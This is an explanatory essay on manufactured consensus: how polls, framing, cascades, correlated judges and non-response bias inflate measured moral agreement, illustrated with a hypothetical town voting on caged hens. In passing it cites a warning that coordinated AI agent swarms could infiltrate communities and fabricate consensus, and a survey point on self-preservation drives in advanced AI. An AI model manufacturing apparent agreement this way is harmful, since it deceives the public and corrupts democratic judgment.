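# Manufactured consensus and the measurement of moral agreement

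## What agreement measures record, and what moral convergence would require

Manufactured consensus is apparent agreement produced by the way someone gathered, prompted or counted opinions, or by pressure on the people who hold them. It would have appeared whether or not the view had good reasons behind it. The idea matters in ethics because governments, researchers and technology companies put moral statements to large numbers of people and publish the share who agree. A high or rising share sometimes means that people are coming round to a better moral view, and readers often take it that way, but several things besides what people think can also push it up.

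### Definitions and a worked example

The simplest measure of agreement is the endorsement rate, the share of respondents who say they agree with a statement. *Measured agreement* is whatever an instrument reports as agreement, whether a survey, a vote, a consultation or a ranking algorithm. *Moral convergence* occurs when people who once differed on a moral question come to hold the same view. It is *warranted convergence* when the process behind the change responds to good reasons, so that the agreement supports the view. *Manufactured consensus* is measured agreement produced by means that would have produced it whether or not the view was warranted.

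In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, the council is considering the statement "Hens should not be kept in cages". Four thousand residents firmly agree and 4,000 firmly disagree. The other 2,000 have no settled view, but half lean towards agreement and half lean against, so true support is 5,000, or 50%. Because these 2,000 are easily swayed, the endorsement rate among all adults could be anywhere from 40%, if they all say no, to 60%, if they all say yes, without any firmly decided resident changing their mind.

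Now suppose the council runs an open online poll in spring. Five hundred supporters and 500 opponents reply, and the council reports 50% support. When it repeats the poll in autumn, a local animal charity emails the link to its members. Fifteen hundred supporters and the same 500 opponents reply, and the figure is 75%. Measured agreement has risen by 25 points, though no resident has changed their mind. There has been no moral convergence, and therefore no warranted convergence. If the local paper reports that the town has turned against cages, it is reporting a manufactured consensus.

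Consensus can be manufactured without anyone planning it. In this story, the charity did nothing dishonest and the council did not set out to mislead anyone. The same email to an equally keen membership would have produced the same jump for a bad cause, so the jump gives an outsider no reason to think better of this one. The view may still be right, and keeping hens in cages may well be indefensible.

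People can also sincerely change their minds without good reason. Michael Smith, Michael Huemer and others argue that moral opinion has converged over the centuries on matters such as slavery, and that the best explanation is that people have discovered moral truths. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, the philosopher Hassan grants the convergence for the sake of argument and asks what caused it. An audience may be won over by a gifted speaker with a poor argument. People may go along with a majority because they lack the courage to dissent. A minority living under another group's institutions may lose the means of sustaining its own outlook. Hassan calls such causes "arational" because they do not stem from rational moral debate, and concludes that convergence gives little support to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, without a history of how the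 convergence came about.

The point also applies to much smaller claims. Suppose that after ten years all 10,000 residents oppose cages. Perhaps a vet published injury records from local farms, and the residents who had supported cages checked the records and changed their minds. Or perhaps landlords stopped renewing the leases of farmers who spoke up for cages, and their children grew up hearing one side. The endorsement rate is 100% in both histories, but only the first could be warranted convergence. A town could also converge on the opposite answer, which good reasons might favour, and the endorsement rate would then fall towards zero.

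### From consent to consensus

The vocabulary goes back to *Public Opinion* (1922), in which the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of the "manufacture of consent". He meant the way leaders decide which facts the public will learn, "in what setting, in what guise". He described how, in the First World War, France never published its casualty lists, while Britain, America and Germany spread the reporting of a big battle's losses over long periods so that the public would not form a single impression of the total. He thought the practice was very old, and that psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved it.

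Lippmann's remarks on leadership apply directly to public consultations. Wise leaders, he wrote, take at least their subordinates far enough into their confidence "to make them feel that they have freely willed the result". He thought this involved some illusion even when the leader was sincere, because many of those consulted would agree without the time or background to weigh the choices. He still did not want leaders to leave opinion to form unaided, because in his view nobody can judge affairs beyond their own reach by intuition or conscience alone, and programmes do not arise in many minds at once.

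Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations profession, took a much more positive view. Bernays (1947), in *The Engineering of Consent*, defined the phrase as the use of thorough knowledge, scientific principles and tried practices in "getting people to support ideas and programs". He called this the essence of the democratic process, since it rests on the freedom to persuade. His method begins with research into what a public believes and whom it follows, then moves to themes that appeal to its motives and planned events that will make news. The opinion survey is already part of the campaign, because the research has what he called a "double-barreled effect". While surveying group leaders, the consent engineer learns their prejudices and also finds out which of them will run campaigns of their own.

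Bernays conceded that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully, and that people can win undeserved good will and keep it long enough to do a lot of damage. His safeguard was the conscience of the practitioner, who should refuse causes he cannot respect. Bernays's concession comes close to the definition of manufactured consensus given above, because if a technique serves good and bad causes equally well, the agreement it produces is not evidence that a cause is good.

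Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky took up Lippmann's phrase as an accusation in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988). In their "propaganda model", news in the United States passes through five filters: media ownership, dependence on advertisers, reliance on official and corporate sources, "flak" (organised complaint and pressure), and anti-communist ideology. Herman later gave the example, in *The Propaganda Model* (2000), of two crackdowns on trade unions in the early 1980s. American media condemned the one in communist Poland but paid little attention to an equally brutal one in Turkey, whose government Washington liked.

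Herman rejected critics' readings of the book as a conspiracy theory or as a claim that the public believes whatever it reads. He argued that the filters work mainly through the independent choices of many people, and he called intent "an unmeasurable red herring". He also insisted that the model describes how media behave and leaves open how far audiences are persuaded. Much of the public, he pointed out, refused to follow elite opinion on the Vietnam War and the North American Free Trade Agreement. He thought the system's power lay partly in giving "the appearance of democratic consent". The three uses therefore differ in what is manufactured. Bernays wanted real support, while Herman and Chomsky thought policy could go ahead with an elite consensus, a confused public and the appearance of public approval.

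Samuel Woolley's *Manufacturing Consensus* (2023) studies people who create the appearance of approval by building automated accounts and running fake profiles for political clients. In a review of the book, *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*, Park (2026) explains that the title deliberately uses "consensus" instead of "consent". Twentieth-century propagandists tried to build genuine approval, whereas Woolley's subjects create an "illusion of popularity" and count on real people to join what seems to be the winning side. Journalists can then strengthen the illusion by treating inflated counts of likes and shares as public sentiment. Park also notes that Woolley chose not to quantify the activity of automated accounts, which makes it hard to judge the scale of these campaigns against ordinary political movements. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can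 threaten democracy*, warned that groups of coordinated AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus efficiently.

Woolley's sense of "manufactured consensus" is narrower than the one defined above. The wider sense includes his fake crowds, but also sincere opinions that someone brought about by means that did not depend on whether those opinions were warranted.

### The chain from a view to a published figure

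Several steps separate a resident's opinion of cages from a headline about the town, and at each one someone makes a choice or something can go wrong.

| Link | In the town | What can move the figure at this link |
|---|---|---|
| A person's view | A resident thinks cages are wrong, or leans that way | Persuasion, by people or by language models; the sight of an apparent majority |
| Population | The council counts all 10,000 adults | A boundary that leaves some group out |
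| Those who answer | 2,000 people reply to the autumn poll | Self-selection (people decide for themselves whether to take part, so those who answer differ from those who do not); attrition (participants drop out before the final measurement); astroturfing (an organised campaign passes for spontaneous public support) |
| Wording | "Hens should not be kept in cages" | Framing effects (a new presentation of the same facts changes people's judgment); vague terms to which people with different views can all say yes; an AI mediator (a language-model system that turns several people's opinions into a statement meant to win their joint approval) |
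| Reply | The resident ticks "agree" | The choice of answers on offer; reluctance to stand apart from an apparent majority |
| Scoring rule | 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75% | Bridging (scoring a statement by its support among people who usually disagree, instead of by total support) |
| Label | "The town agrees" | The threshold at which someone calls a figure a consensus |

Even if all 10,000 adults reply honestly, the council can get several different figures from the same opinions. Suppose that 2,000 of the adults live in an outlying farming district, where 500 support the statement and 1,500 oppose it. If the council decides that the district is not part of the town, support is 4,500 out of 8,000, or 56%. If it keeps the district but adds a "not sure" box, and all the leaners tick it, the endorsement rate drops to 40%. Excluding the "not sure" replies brings it back to 50%. A simple bridging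 rule, which takes the lower of the support rates inside and outside the farming district, gives 25%.

The label is the easiest step to overlook, because it comes after the percentages have been calculated. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 57% of its sample agreed that future AI systems may deserve moral patienthood, meaning that they would matter morally for their own sake. The paper calls this "moderate consensus". It also lists, among its points of consensus, a claim about self-preservation drives in advanced AI that 51% accepted. The paper reports these percentages openly, so the label isn't deceptive, but a reader who remembers only the word "consensus" would hardly guess that more than four in ten did not agree with the first claim and nearly half did not agree with the second.

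The same word can also cover different quantities. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), a review of research on AI tools for group discussion, lists measures that include the similarity in meaning between participants' statements, shifts on a six-point opinion scale before and after discussion, and participants' satisfaction and sense of fairness. These measures can change independently. Residents might leave a meeting about hens pleased with how the chair treated them but with their opinions unchanged. Their written statements might grow more alike because they had picked up one another's vocabulary.

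Some developers of such tools have themselves raised the problem of labels. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which describes a language model that drafts consensus statements, warns that someone might misrepresent the minority by presenting a statement as unanimous, or use the statement to justify otherwise unwarranted actions.

### Agreement as an indicator of moral progress

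Although many people handle each figure, agreement is used to track moral progress largely because the alternatives are hard. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the philosophical literature, reports disagreement even about what progress is. It can be defined broadly as any morally desirable change, or narrowly to include only some desirable changes, such as those that people bring about by exercising or improving their moral capacities. A tyrant's death from cancer would not qualify under that narrow definition.

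The criteria for progress are just as contested. A utilitarian might look at total happiness, and a Kantian at how often people act from respect for others as ends in themselves. Peter Singer asks whether the circle of beings whose interests count has widened. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that governments ought to secure for everyone, including bodily health, practical reason and relations with other species. Anyone who measures progress by one of these criteria has to defend the theory behind it first and then find data that are difficult to collect.

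An endorsement rate seems to avoid all this. It is inexpensive to collect, a council can compare it from year to year, and a utilitarian and a Kantian can both read it without first resolving their disagreement. Sauer and colleagues report that several philosophers rely on agreement in a similar way. They avoid the question of criteria by starting from changes they assume most people would call progress, then trying to explain how those changes came about. Critics reply that this takes the status quo for granted and may reinforce it.

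Counting how many people agree is less neutral than it looks, however. It gives a firm conviction and a passing inclination the same weight, and it gives no weight to anyone outside the population, including hens. A town in which every adult agreed that the suffering of hens did not matter would have perfect agreement, yet it would rank below the divided town on Singer's criterion. Sauer and colleagues themselves favour a multidimensional conception of progress, partly because focusing on a single aspect risks "moral blindness".

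Measures of agreement become even less reliable when agreement is a target. Suppose the council announces that it will ban cages once support reaches 60%, and tells an official to get there by October. The official could arrange public hearings with farmers and vets, but these would be slow and might well move opinion the other way. It would be quicker to circulate the poll through the charity again, replace the statement with "Hens deserve decent treatment", or stop counting the farming district. Without a target, a jump in the figure would be some reason to think opinion had shifted. Once the official chooses methods for their effect on the figure, a jump mostly reflects that choice. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

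The council would also lose sight of its dissenters, who may have the information it most needs. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on a set of OpenAI-funded experiments in public input, observes that many of the teams assumed there must be some way to agree on principles. One project, led by the British policy institute Chatham House and the Taiwanese consultation group vTaiwan, started instead from the concern that too much emphasis on consensus could hide the variety of opinion. Representatives of vTaiwan said they use statements only to start face-to-face negotiations.

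Agreement figures can serve a similar purpose in research. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a study of public participation in the design of urban space, uses them to find where judgments are stable and where they diverge, but does not treat them as proof of a single correct assessment. It treats low agreement as a possible sign that people really disagree, that the answer depends on context, or that the question was ambiguous. A council that took this approach would treat its 50% as a reason to ask people in the farming district what they object to.

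## When agreement is evidence for a moral view

Agreement is evidence for a view only if it was more likely to arise if the view was warranted than if it was not. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the agreement should change that probability. Suppose a visitor to the town thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the case against cages is sound. She then learns that most residents oppose cages after a year of open debate. She estimates that such a debate would produce that majority 60% of the time if the case were sound and 20% of the time if it were not. Multiplying each figure by 0.5 gives 0.3 and 0.1, so her new probability that the case is sound is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

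Now suppose that the town had a saturation advertising campaign instead of a debate, and that the campaign would have produced the majority 90% of the time whether or not the case was sound. The visitor's probability that the case is sound is then 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, which is where she started. The majority was more likely in this history than in the first, but only the ratio between the two likelihoods matters, and that has dropped from 3:1 to 1:1, so she has learned that the campaign worked but nothing about cages.

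The *symmetry test* compares how probable a reported agreement was if the view is warranted with how probable it was if the view is not. The further the first probability exceeds the second, the stronger the agreement is as evidence for the view. Agreement fails the test when the two are equal, and manufactured consensus is agreement that fails the test. Such agreement leaves the view as probable as it was before the agreement was reported.

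Most observers do not know whether agreement came from a debate or a campaign. If the visitor thinks the two equally probable, she should average their likelihoods, which gives 0.75 if the view is sound and 0.55 if it is not. Her probability then rises only to about 0.58, so the possibility of a campaign removes about two-thirds of the gain. Agreement can also count against a view. If an industry buys endorsements mostly when its arguments are failing, a wave of endorsements might be 30% likely for a sound case and 60% likely for an unsound one, and the visitor should lower her probability to a third.

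The philosopher Alvin Goldman applied the same rule to individuals. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* reports his view that one person's agreement with another carries weight only to the extent that the first person is more likely to agree if the view is true than if it is false. *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey, 2025) quotes Goldman's extreme examples of consensus that does not guarantee rationality, such as consensus produced by brainwashing or "the threat of the rack".

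### Condorcet's jury theorem and correlated judges

The best-known argument for trusting large majorities is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. He considered a vote between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters decide. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is greater than one half. The voters are also right or wrong independently of one another, so one voter's error is no evidence about whether the others are right. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

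If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, rising to about 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, enlarging the group makes the majority less likely to be right, and in a group of 101 it is right about 2% of the time.

Independence is the assumption that public opinion most obviously violates. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain that votes can be correlated without any voter influencing another, because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances. If one voter goes wrong, it is more likely that something they all relied on was misleading.

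Suppose everyone in the town relies on one vet's report about injuries to caged hens. The report is sound with probability 0.8. When it is sound, each resident judges correctly 70% of the time, and when it is misleading, only 30% of the time. A resident picked at random is therefore right 62% of the time. If 101 residents had that accuracy independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Because they share the report, their majority is right about 80% of the time, which is how often the report is sound, and polling all 10,000 adults would not improve on that.

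A standard formula from sampling theory shows how much correlation costs. If *n* judgments each have the same variance and every pair has correlation *r*, their average is as variable as the average of this many independent judgments:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10 independent judges. A million judges would still count as about 10, because the result approaches 1/*r* as the group grows. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. Ten independent judges with 60% accuracy reach the right answer about 73% of the time if they settle ties by tossing a coin, whereas a thousand would almost always reach it. A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme, since the vet's report in the example produces one of about 0.11.

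Once we know whether the shared report is sound, the residents' remaining errors may well be independent. But Dietrich and Spiekermann show that fixing the shared causes in this way tends to break the theorem's other assumption, competence. If the report is misleading, residents are wrong more often than right, and a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. The version of the theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann prefer assumes only that circumstances favour accuracy more often than they hinder it to the same degree. Under that assumption, larger groups of equally competent people still do better, but their reliability levels off below certainty.

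Discussion gives people more sources in common, which makes their votes less independent, but it often makes each of them better informed. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a hypothetical group whose members are right 40% of the time before deliberating and 80% afterwards. Such a group should talk despite the loss of independence. They add that discussion can spread misleading evidence or give a bad opinion leader too much influence, so they conclude only that it usually helps.

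### Information cascades

A group can also waste information it already has. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who decide one after another, where each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose. In an informational cascade, it becomes rational for a person to follow the others regardless of her own evidence.

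Suppose residents at a meeting take turns saying whether the case against cages is sound. Each has privately looked into the matter and formed an impression that has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. They hear one another's verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

1. The first resident has only her own impression, so she reports it.
2. The second can infer the first's impression from her verdict. If his own matches, he agrees. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
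3. If the first two both said yes, the third should say yes even if her own impression is no. The first yes reveals a favourable impression and the second probably does. Taking her own doubts into account, the case against cages is still about 57% likely to be sound.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have said yes regardless, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He faces the same choice as she did and also says yes, and so does everyone after him.

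If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third resident is in the same position as the first. The chance that this is still happening after ten speakers is well below one in a thousand. By the formula in the 1992 paper, about 25% of cascades at this level of accuracy settle on the wrong answer. A single resident would be wrong 30% of the time, so a unanimous hall is only slightly more reliable than its first speaker. If the residents had pooled their impressions instead, even a hundred or so of them would almost never have been wrong.

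Under the symmetry test, the visitor should count a run of yeses as support for the case, because such a run is about three times as likely if the case is sound as if it is not. But once the first two people have said yes, further yeses add no support. She should be about 75% confident at that point and still about 75% confident after the whole town has said yes.

Nobody in the model wants to please the crowd or fears standing out, so the mechanism is separate from the pressure to conform studied in psychology experiments. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives a real case of learning from others' choices, in which patients turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

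Cascades are also fragile, because the people in them remain close to indifferent. If someone at the meeting read out one more piece of evidence against the majority, only as accurate as a single resident's impression, later residents with private doubts would have reason to voice them again. A town that seems to have changed its moral outlook overnight may therefore have had very little evidence for either position. More accurate private impressions make wrong cascades rarer in the simple model above, but the economists Pastine and Pastine showed that this does not hold in general.

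### When a consensus indicates knowledge

The models start with known probabilities, which nobody has for a real consensus. Philosophers of science have therefore looked for features that an outsider could check. Aviezer Tucker (2003), whose account Miller sets out in detail, proposed that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions hold. Nobody coerced the people in it, there are enough of them, and they are "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that they share no other property, such as an interest or an ideology, that could explain their agreement. Tucker compares this with a controlled experiment. If the members of a test group have nothing in common except the treatment, the treatment probably caused the effect. Soviet biologists' agreement on Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation fails the first condition, since dissenters risked the Gulag.

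Miller's main objection is that members of a diverse group can agree for different bad reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An eminent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies had little interest in a disease that a single course of antibiotics could cure. These separate influences all supported the consensus, which Barry Marshall challenged in 1984 by infecting himself with the bacteria.

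Miller also gives a moral example in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree on the most basic points of doctrine, but all reject homosexuality. He argues that this agreement is accidental and does not make their position more credible, because people have so many interests and opinions that very different groups are bound to agree on something. Support for a moral statement from left and right, or from several religions, therefore rules out some explanations of the agreement but not all of them.

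Miller's own account keeps the idea of explaining a consensus but changes the conditions. People must mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same basic standards of evidence. Several kinds of evidence must appear to support the view. And the group must be socially diverse. He defends the last condition with a hypothetical consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiological and laboratory studies all seem to support it, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded every one. The evidence still looks as varied, but the funding is now a better explanation of the agreement than knowledge is. Jacob Stegenga disagrees that diversity is strictly necessary. He thinks more rigorous methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity may interfere with them.

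Sometimes experts knowingly present more agreement than they have. Miller cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation by leading American geneticists, who hid major disagreements about safe doses. According to the historian John Beatty, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. Miller calls such agreement "non-cognitive" because it would probably have formed whether or not the view was true. It therefore fails the symmetry test, even though everyone who signed the report was an expert.

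On most of these accounts, agreement in an ordinary opinion survey is weak evidence. Steve Fuller, another philosopher Miller discusses, treats the agreement found in a random survey as the standard case of "accidental" consensus. Respondents reach the same answer separately, for their own reasons, and may understand the question differently. Miller accepts that such agreement cannot show knowledge. A 75% endorsement rate in the town would therefore be weak evidence even with a perfect sample and no campaign, unless someone also found out what the residents meant and why they agreed.

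Philosophers also dispute how much agreement counts when people got their view from someone else. Goldman's example is a guru with blindly obedient followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. But agreement among people who influence one another can still count as evidence. Miller points out that critical discussion and division of labour make people depend on one another, and that both can make their shared conclusion more trustworthy. The epistemologist Jennifer Lackey has similarly defended dependent believers who weigh up their source and watch for contrary evidence. Goldman allows that someone who hears a claim and reflects on it critically is partly independent.

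A small calculation suggests how to judge particular cases. Suppose a vet who is right 70% of the time says that the case against cages is sound. If a follower who always agrees with her also says so, the probability that she is right stays at 70%. If a second, equally accurate vet reaches the same conclusion independently, it rises to about 84%. Suppose instead that a farmer hears the argument from the first vet and checks her reasoning. If he agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 50% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement raises the probability to about 81%. Although he would never have considered the matter without her, his agreement adds most of what the second vet's would, because he is more likely to disagree when she is wrong.

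This is also why deferring to a majority is different from examining its reasons. *No Testimonial Route to Consensus* (2012) (the paper's title) argues

 that any strategy of deferring to majorities runs into serious problems, even where Condorcet's theorem applies. Whatever the merits of deferring for the person who does it, it weakens the evidence for everyone else. A resident who agrees because most others do has added a vote to the total but no judgment of her own.

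### Moral convergence and moral facts

Marshall could test the theory of ulcers by experiment, but no comparable experiment could establish whether a hen's suffering matters. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether moral agreement can be evidence of anything beyond shared attitudes.

Michael Huemer, one of the realists who explain moral convergence as the discovery of moral truths, thinks agreement can be evidence for a moral view. He argues that over the past few centuries, societies with very different traditions have become more liberal, increasingly treating people as moral equals, respecting individuals and using less violence and coercion. For example, people stopped defending slavery, judicial torture declined and women gained the vote.

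The argument passes the symmetry test only if this convergence would have been much less likely had liberal values not been correct. Critics doubt this, because growing wealth, trade, colonial rule and the imitation of powerful states could all have spread a liberal outlook whatever its merits. Hassan calls such causes arational. They also make national histories less independent of one another as evidence. If the moral histories of 190 countries were correlated at 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

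Huemer replies that such causes might explain individual reforms, but that it would then be a coincidence for so many separate reforms to point the same way. This is a good reply to a list of unrelated causes. It is less effective against a single cause that could have influenced all the reforms, such as rising wealth.

Sharon Street's debunking challenge starts with natural selection. Ancestors who cared for their children and returned favours tended to leave more descendants, and would have done so whether or not any moral facts existed independently of human attitudes. Street argues that people who believe in such facts therefore face a dilemma. If selection had nothing to do with the facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the values it gave us to match them. If selection favoured ancestors who could detect the facts, that is a scientific hypothesis, and a worse one than the simpler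 hypothesis that certain attitudes helped people survive and reproduce. On this argument, even universal agreement that parents should care for their children would fail the symmetry test.

Huemer sees liberal convergence as an answer to this challenge. He argues that selection would favour loyalty to one's own group and indifference to strangers, whereas liberal values extend concern to outsiders and have spread too quickly for genetic change to explain, so he credits moral reflection. Street responds to such appeals that people reflect by testing some of their values against others, and selection has influenced all of these values. Realists answer that every kind of inquiry has to start from judgments it cannot independently check. Some also use a moral premise, such as that survival is generally good, to explain why selection would have pushed people towards true moral beliefs. Street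 thinks this assumes what is in dispute. Much therefore depends on whether someone may rely on moral judgments while checking whether moral judgments are reliable.

A more basic objection is that the calculations above make no sense for morality. A judge who is "60% accurate" must be accurate about something, and if there are no moral facts, it is unclear what that could be. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that jury theorems don't require full moral realism. They require only a standard of correctness that exists before the group deliberates and votes, and this could be one that a society has already constructed for itself. The theorem does not apply if the vote itself settles what is right, and it does not apply straightforwardly to theories on which agreement under ideal conditions makes a norm valid.

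People who reject moral facts can still accept part of this reply. The residents' views about cages depend partly on whether caged hens are in pain and how often they break bones, and beliefs about those facts can be accurate in the ordinary sense. Residents can also contradict themselves or misjudge what follows from values they already hold. A sceptic can apply the symmetry test to all of that. But the sceptic will deny that agreement on the remaining question, how much a hen's pain matters against the price of eggs, is evidence of anything except how the residents feel. A realist will say that this question has an answer like any other, and that agreement among careful judges is some evidence of what the answer is.

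Even then, the realist has to show that the judges are more often right than wrong. DNA tests sometimes show that a jury convicted the wrong person, which gives some indication of how reliable juries are, but no test will ever show whether the town is right about the moral status of hens. Anyone who applies Condorcet's theorem to the town's vote therefore has to argue for the residents' competence on moral grounds, and people who reject the verdict will probably reject those grounds too.

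## Who answers: self-selection and dropout

We have to know whether a majority exists before we can ask whether it is likely to be right. An open poll counts only the people who chose to reply, and they may differ from everyone else on what the poll asks about.

Suppose the council in the hypothetical town puts its statement about caged hens online again, and this time no charity circulates the link. Half of the town's 10,000 adults support the statement, but supporters feel more strongly, so 5% of them answer, compared with 2% of opponents. The council receives 250 yeses and 100 noes and reports 71% support.

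The council then invites the 350 respondents to a series of evening discussions, with a second poll at the end. Opponents find themselves outnumbered and 30% of them stop coming, while only 10% of supporters do. In the second poll, 225 people vote yes and 70 vote no, which puts support at 76%. The council could truthfully announce that support among participants was five points higher after the discussions, although nobody changed their mind.

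The first error is non-response bias and the second is attrition bias. Low turnout alone causes neither. If 2% of each group had answered, the council would have received only 200 replies, but its figure would have been right.

### Meng's identity

The error in such a figure is the support among respondents minus the support in the whole population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that it is always the product of three factors:

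error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and holding the opinion, and *f* is the share of the population that answers. The standard deviation of the opinion, *σ*, measures how divided the population is. For a yes-or-no question, it peaks at 0.5 when opinion splits evenly.

In the town, *f* is 0.035, so the middle factor is about 5.25, and *σ* is 0.5. The correlation is about 0.082. The product of the three is 0.214, which is the 21-point error. This correlation is very weak. Knowing a resident's opinion would barely help anyone guess whether she had replied, since whichever opinion she held, she probably had not. But with so few replies, the middle factor multiplies the correlation by more than five.

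The identity is algebraic, so it holds however people came to answer, although Meng assumes that their answers are accurate. The council cannot use it to work out how wrong its poll is, because calculating *ρ* requires knowing the true figure. It does explain why random sampling works. A random draw gives supporters and opponents the same chance of selection, which keeps *ρ* close to zero, typically around 1/√*N* in a population of *N* people. That is 0.01 in the town, so the council's error is about eight times what a random sample of 350 would typically produce. In a city of a million with the same correlation, the error would be about 80 times that of a random sample of the same size.

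If the council advertises the poll and doubles both response rates, it gets 500 yeses and 200 noes, which is still 71% yes. The usual margin of error, which covers only chance in random sampling, shrinks from about five points to about three, so the council becomes more confident in the same wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Even if the extra replies were balanced enough to hold the correlation at 0.08, the council would need answers from about 65% of all adults to reduce the actual error to three points.

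The error can also be expressed as an effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would typically be just as far off. For the council's 350 replies, it is about five. Meng made the same calculation for the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, replies from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

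### Surveys with a known answer

There is no official count of moral opinions, so researchers test surveys on matters where a count exists, such as vaccination. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys from the first half of 2021 with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose against COVID-19. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 every two weeks, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos about 1,000 a week.

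In May, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 points, estimating 70% when the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Census survey overestimated it by 14 points. The small panel was much more accurate, and its confidence intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below ten.

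Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. The Facebook survey could reach only active users, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. Its organisers did not correct for education or race. This omission explains part of the error, but the Census Bureau corrected for both and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points.

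If a council's yearly poll gives a figure that is too high, the trend may be wrong too, because the error can change from year to year. In the vaccine surveys, the errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, argues that Meng's correlation does not help in judging whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends, and that the correlation can rise without any increase in sampling bias. In the town, for example, doubling both response rates raises the correlation from 0.08 to 0.12 but leaves the error unchanged. This does not make the trend in the vaccine surveys reliable, because there the error itself grew.

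Vaccination surveys in Germany and India were also inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found statistically significant errors in 29 of 34 German surveys, and 24 of those were overestimates. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that an Indian survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14.

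Elections provide another check. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's identity to a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The organisers chose respondents to match the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but the sample still under-represented Trump voters in every state. The estimate from 4,222 respondents in Texas was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 19, and the estimate from 88 respondents in Wyoming was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 17.

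Chooi assumed that the correlation in 2024 was the same as in 2016 and subtracted the bias it implied, which cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. This worked because the two correlations were similar and the earlier one could be calculated from the 2016 election result. The council has no such record, since no official count will ever show how many residents think cages are wrong.

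### Recruiting a citizens' assembly

Citizens' assemblies bring together residents, often a few dozen, to discuss a public question and make recommendations. Their organisers try to avoid the problems of open polls by inviting people at random. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, describe the usual procedure. Organisers send thousands of invitations, and typically 2 to 5% of recipients respond. These volunteers form a pool that tends to over-represent groups such as college graduates. The organisers then draw a panel from the pool under quotas, which might require between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.

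Quotas make the panel resemble the population, but they give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. If 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates and a panel of 20 must be half graduates, each graduate has a 12.5% chance of a place and everyone else has a 50% chance. Many overlapping quotas can make the inequality extreme. In one real pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, the average chance was 6.4%, but an older selection algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less.

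Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEXIMIN to make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. It builds a collection of possible panels that each satisfy every quota, and assigns each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel at random using these probabilities. In the pool of 1,727, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

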